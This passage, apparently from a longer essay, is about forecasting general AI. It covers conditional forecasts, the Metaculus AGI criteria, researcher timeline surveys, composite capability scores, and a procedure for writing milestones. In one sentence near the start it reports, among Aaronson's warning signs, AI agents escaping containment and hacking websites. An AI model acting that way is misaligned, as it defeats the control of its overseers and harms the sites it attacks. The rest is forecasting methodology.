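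It is sometimes right to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence after a machine succeeds at it. People had good reason to do this with chess after 1997, since they could see that Deep Blue did nothing else. The same test should apply to the Riemann hypothesis. It would be reasonable to demote it because leading models still fail at designing useful evaluations, but not only because a machine has now solved it. Besides mathematics, Aaronson's case rests on other old warning signs that he thinks have appeared, including AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites.

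In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they seemed unable to produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. He dropped that reason after they solved important open problems in mathematics, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The mathematics gave him reason to reconsider his forecast, but the benchmark provided most of the evidence for revising it. The benchmark result is also slight evidence of broad ability, because political forecasting has no equivalent of a proof checker, although every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened.

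### Writing the revision down first

In a conditional forecast, someone states what they will believe if an event happens and if it doesn't. Writing the forecast down beforehand helps them avoid reading too much into a success, because they chose their estimate while calm. It also helps keep them from deciding after a success that the task shows less about general ability than they had thought, because their earlier estimate is on record.

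Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold at the Olympiad, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff (a very sudden rise in AI's power) from 30% to 50%. These revisions correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He also listed things he would not learn much about from a gold medal, including deep facts about intelligence and how well one can extrapolate trends.

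A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the revised probabilities after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Christiano gave gold an 8% chance, so if gold would raise his forecast from 25% to 40%, the absence of gold by 2025 should have lowered it to 23.7%. Anyone who plans to become more confident after a success but not less confident after a failure is making an error.

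Christiano had also said he would revise his forecast less if an AI won gold in only some years without being able to solve the hardest problems. A commenter with experience of setting contest problems had warned that on an exam like the one in 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points while the hardest problem stayed far out of reach. The 2025 models scored exactly 35 without solving the hardest problem, so by Christiano's own rule his new figure should have been between 25% and 40%.

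Memory is less reliable than a record like this. When the Olympiad result came in, another reader of the post admitted to having forgotten which views had led to the disagreement. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another example of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

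The example at the start of this section would look like this as a conditional forecast, assuming that success at the open-ended tasks has an 80% chance if ability is broad and 20% if it is confined:

| What happens | Chance that ability is broad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| No proof by the deadline | 20% |
| A proof | 46% |
| A proof, then failure at the open-ended tasks | 18% |
| A proof, then success at the open-ended tasks | 77% |

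The last two rows are the most useful, because in them the forecaster commits to a second test before the excitement over the first. They also show how far believers and sceptics should each be willing to move. A believer who wouldn't drop to 18% after the failure, or a sceptic who wouldn't rise to 77% after the success, was assuming different likelihoods and should write those down instead.

The wording of a forecast needs as much care as the numbers. "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" could mean that a model worked alone or that an expert guided it for six weeks. A forecaster might reasonably assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to the first and 1.3 to the second, which would raise a 30% forecast to 56% or 36%. Someone who had not decided beforehand which meaning counted could have picked whichever figure suited them on 20 November.

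## Choosing milestones that track broad ability

A milestone is a stated achievement that forecasters use to mark or date progress in AI. Agreeing in advance on what counts as reaching a milestone helps only if reaching it is a good sign of broad ability. Many popular milestones would mislead people even if their wording were perfectly clear.

### How a milestone misleads

People choose some milestones for their prestige, such as beating the world chess champion, which Deep Blue did with almost no other ability. Other milestones are popular because they are easy to check. Forecasts need clear results, but these milestones tend to be reached early because they are also the easiest to train for. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, has a name that suggests nothing will remain to be tested. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the benchmark designers'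 more modest claim that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". A perfect score would therefore be no evidence about open-ended work.

Developers prepare for a milestone once it has a name. Meta's Llama 4 models had impressive benchmark scores when they came out in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Anyone who read the published scores as a sign of breadth was therefore crediting one model with the results of several.

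Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 with a score on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose creation OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI had agreed with Epoch AI to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, because a weak promise doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it, though outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

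Finally, a milestone's wording may let a narrow system pass. "AI reaches silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad" came true in 2024 with the help of AlphaProof, which worked only in the formal proof language Lean and needed days for some problems. The time limits in Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky would have excluded that result, but a faster AlphaProof could still have met them.

### The Metaculus questions on general AI

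Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as broadly able as people. Two of the best-known forecasts of it come from Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier question. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a conversation test by text
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, from images of the pages
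- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must be unified, which is meant to rule out four separate programs under one name. But a developer could meet this requirement by training one language model further on exactly these four tasks. The system would then use the same parameters for all four and still be a specialist in them.

The harder question also requires a single unified system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the wording as of March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a version of the same question on a prediction market. The left column of this table lists the criteria, and the right column lists ways developers could prepare a specialised system for each.

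| Criterion | How a specialised system could meet it |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a computer | Train it to imitate people, including their mistakes and their slowness |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | Practise on that kit, whose instructions are public |
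| Average at least 90% across the subjects in MMLU | Train on similar multiple-choice questions, or on the questions themselves, which have been public since 2020 |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer | Train by reward on programming problems that come with tests |

The Turing test is by far the hardest of these to pass with a narrow system, because a judge can ask about anything. But the criterion is inconsistent, because it requires a system that can "reliably" pass, yet a single demonstration is enough to meet it. A system that passes only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

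A system could also average 90% over MMLU's 57 subjects while scoring zero in one of them, if it averaged 91.6% in the other 56. Manifold's version rules this out by requiring at least 75% in every subject.

The question can also exclude an AI with broad ability. An AI that could do all office work, but could not control a robot's hands well enough to build a model car, would not meet its criteria. But none of the criteria requires completing a long project or choosing a problem worth working on, the kinds of work on which leading models have done worst.

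Any of three things can settle the question: a demonstration that a system meets all the criteria, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it could meet them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The second is risky because it lets a company settle a question about a product it wants to sell.

In October 2026 Metaculus listed both questions as open, with median dates of September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the harder one. A year earlier the medians had been October 2027 and June 2033. It's odd that the weak question was still open a month after AI had solved a Millennium problem. Perhaps no company has a reason to show one system doing this particular set of tasks, in which case the date depends partly on whether anyone tries.

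Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will judge that the system that resolves the Metaculus question is really AGI. Its price of 76% in favour of "too weak" means little, since it had only seven traders, but more milestones should have a companion question like this one. Forecasters who expect a system without broad ability to reach a milestone could then record that expectation.

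### All tasks and all occupations

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers for their predictions. Some gave dates for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance, along with those from the previous survey:

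| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was decades later in both surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. Some respondents may have read the occupations question as including deployment, but it was only about what would be feasible.

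The gap may also arise partly because the researchers who answered about occupations had to think about particular jobs first. Agreeing that machines will do "every task" is harder after picturing a surgeon at work than when no task comes to mind. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, so anyone who quotes 2047 as the date AI researchers expect should also quote 2116.

Both dates are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers gave them three years before the Riemann proof and the date for every task had already moved 13 years closer between one survey and the next. The series has continued with a 2024 survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

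The newest survey of AGI timelines ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

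These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore a 40% chance overall, and their 75% conditional chance by 2065 is a 60% chance overall. If the chance rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

This definition tracks broad ability much more closely than the Metaculus criteria do, since no amount of practice on a model car or a programming benchmark would satisfy it. Its weakness is that it requires success in "every" occupation. If there were 500 such occupations, and a system had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, its chance of meeting the standard in all of them would be less than 1%. Real chances would not be independent, but one obscure occupation could still delay the milestone for years after AI had transformed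 the rest.

The survey addresses this by asking when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. Panellists can ignore a trivial exception and can refuse to count a system that passes on a technicality. But their standards may rise as AI improves, so the forecast is partly about the panel's future opinions. A footnote to the same results sets a higher standard of performance over a looser range of tasks, describing AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

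### Combining scores from many domains

A composite score avoids relying on any single feat. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives equal weight to ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

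On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. Much of the information in the scores for individual abilities is lost in the total.

In an invented example, system A scores 100 in five domains and 10 in five others, while system B scores 55 in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 55, which hides the difference between them. The geometric mean in this table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

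| Rule | A | B | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 55 | What share of a mixed pile of separate tasks will the system complete? |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 55 | Which system is likelier to finish a project that needs a success in every domain? |
| Minimum | 10 | 55 | How badly might it do at whatever it is worst at? |
| Maximum | 100 | 55 | How well can it do at whatever it is best at? |

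If the scores are percentage chances of success, and a project has one independent step in each domain, a system's chance of finishing is the product of its ten chances, or about 1 in 400 for B and 1 in 100,000 for A. Neither system is likely to finish the project alone, though B is 250 times more likely to than A. But if people can take over the five domains where A is weak, A is a much better choice.

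For some questions about danger, it is right to judge a system by its strongest ability. A system that can design a weapon is dangerous even if it does other tasks badly. Success on one prestigious task is evidence about a system's strongest ability, and people are wrong to treat it as evidence about its average or weakest ability.

The first three rules in the table belong to one family. For n scores and a chosen number p, the power mean is

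M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the generalised mean is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Lower values of p penalise an uneven profile more. At p = −1, A scores 18, while B scores 55 for every p.

GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean and its minimum would also be zero, however good it was at everything else. That is too harsh for many purposes, because a system that can't form memories can still keep notes. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of values of p, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 24% rather than to zero. The lower score is a better warning about gaps, but the choice of range is as arbitrary as the choice of equal weights.

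*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) rejects two assumptions behind many tests of machine intelligence: that a fixed set of tasks can represent it, and that a real inner quality called intelligence explains the scores. The paper keeps only the aim of doing well across many tasks. It compares relying on a fixed set to building a robot for handball and badminton and then finding that it can't play polo. The same objection applies to the ten domains, since developers can prepare for a published list.

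They also want evaluators to look at how success changes with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system completes, they define the spread of its successes by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it completes. Generality is then 1/S. To see how this works, compare a system that completes every task up to difficulty 5 with one that completes half of the tasks at each level up to difficulty 10, because it knows only half of the subjects. Their total success is the same, but the first has a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.15, so the measure does penalise the specialist.

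However, the generality measure gives absurd results when used alone. A system that completes every task up to difficulty 10 can do everything the first system can and more, yet its generality is only 0.11 because its successes cover a wider range. The measure makes sense only for comparing systems with the same total success.

### Whether the numbers have units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that all of these formulas have a problem because no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. But if one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better. The first student's odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and the second's are 2 to 3, so the first's odds are 2.25 times as high. That ratio accurately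 describes their test results, but it isn't the ratio of their mathematical abilities either.

More elaborate scales have the same problem. The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from an assumed curve relating capability to score. Lewis points out that if hours on METR's time horizon were units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

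Because scores lack a common unit, which system has the higher average can depend entirely on the scale. Systems A and B tie at 55. If an evaluator squares every score and divides by 100, A averages 50.5 and B 30.3. If the evaluator instead takes square roots and multiplies by 10, A averages 65.8 and B 74.2. Neither change alters which system is ahead in any domain, yet they produce opposite overall rankings. Comparing lowest domain scores is safer, since B stays ahead under any rescaling that keeps the order of scores and treats all ten domains alike.

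Lewis calls his conclusion a counsel of despair, but scores can still rank systems mostly correctly, so a higher score is some evidence of a better system. The problem also nearly disappears when a test directly measures what someone cares about, as with a sprinter's time or a chess player's results. A company that needs 95% of its invoices processed correctly can count the correct ones without a theory of how capable the software is.

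### A procedure for writing a milestone

The most reliable way to get a useful milestone is therefore to start from a decision and work back to the tasks:

1. Name the decision. A milestone for choosing software may be useless for choosing a career. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, someone worried about their job should watch what employers do with AI more closely than what AI can do in a test.
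2. List the abilities the decision depends on, including the ones that people take for granted in a human colleague. For a hospital buying Watson, that list would have included reading untidy medical records.
3. Include open-ended tasks, and tasks that nobody has announced. Developers can still train for the general kind of work, but that is welcome if the work itself improves.
4. Fix the scoring in advance: the exact system, the number of attempts, the human help, who marks the work, and the rule for combining the marks.
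5. State what failure would mean. If no result would change the decision, the test is not worth running.

Take the milestone "an AI system proves a famous conjecture", and imagine that a biology institute means to use it to decide whether an AI system can plan a laboratory's research with only light supervision. Planning research in biology offers neither a ready-made problem nor a checker to reject mistakes, so a proof would tell the institute little. Rewritten by the procedure, the milestone might read as follows:

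- By the end of 2027, one commercially available system attempts 160 tasks from the work of biologists outside the institute.
- There are 40 tasks of each of four kinds: analysing data, working out why an experiment failed, choosing the next experiment, and planning six months of work.
- The biologists keep the tasks secret until the test. The system gets one attempt at each, with the same background documents that a new researcher would get and no other help.
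- Experienced researchers do the same tasks. A panel marks all the work from 0 to 10 without knowing who or what produced it.
- The system passes if its average is no more than one point below the researchers' average in each of the four kinds.

The last rule sets a minimum for each kind because a laboratory can't make up for badly chosen experiments with excellent data analysis. The one-point margin allows for chance. Without it, a system exactly as good as the researchers would fall below them about half the time in each kind and pass in all four only about one time in sixteen. If marks within each kind have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin raises the chance of passing in all four to 95%. A system that is really two points worse in even one kind would have at most about a 1% chance of passing.

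Ten tasks of each kind would take much less effort, but a system as good as the researchers would then pass only 57% of the time. In the full version, the panel has to mark 320 pieces of work, which is a lot, but still takes less effort than a year of badly planned research.

A pass would justify a trial in only one or two laboratories, because planning six months of work is easier than doing it. If the system failed only at choosing experiments, the institute could use it for the other three kinds of work and leave that choice to people. If it failed at everything, the institute would change nothing and repeat the test a year later with new tasks. If the panel's members often gave the same work very different marks, the institute should improve the marking before drawing any conclusion about the system.
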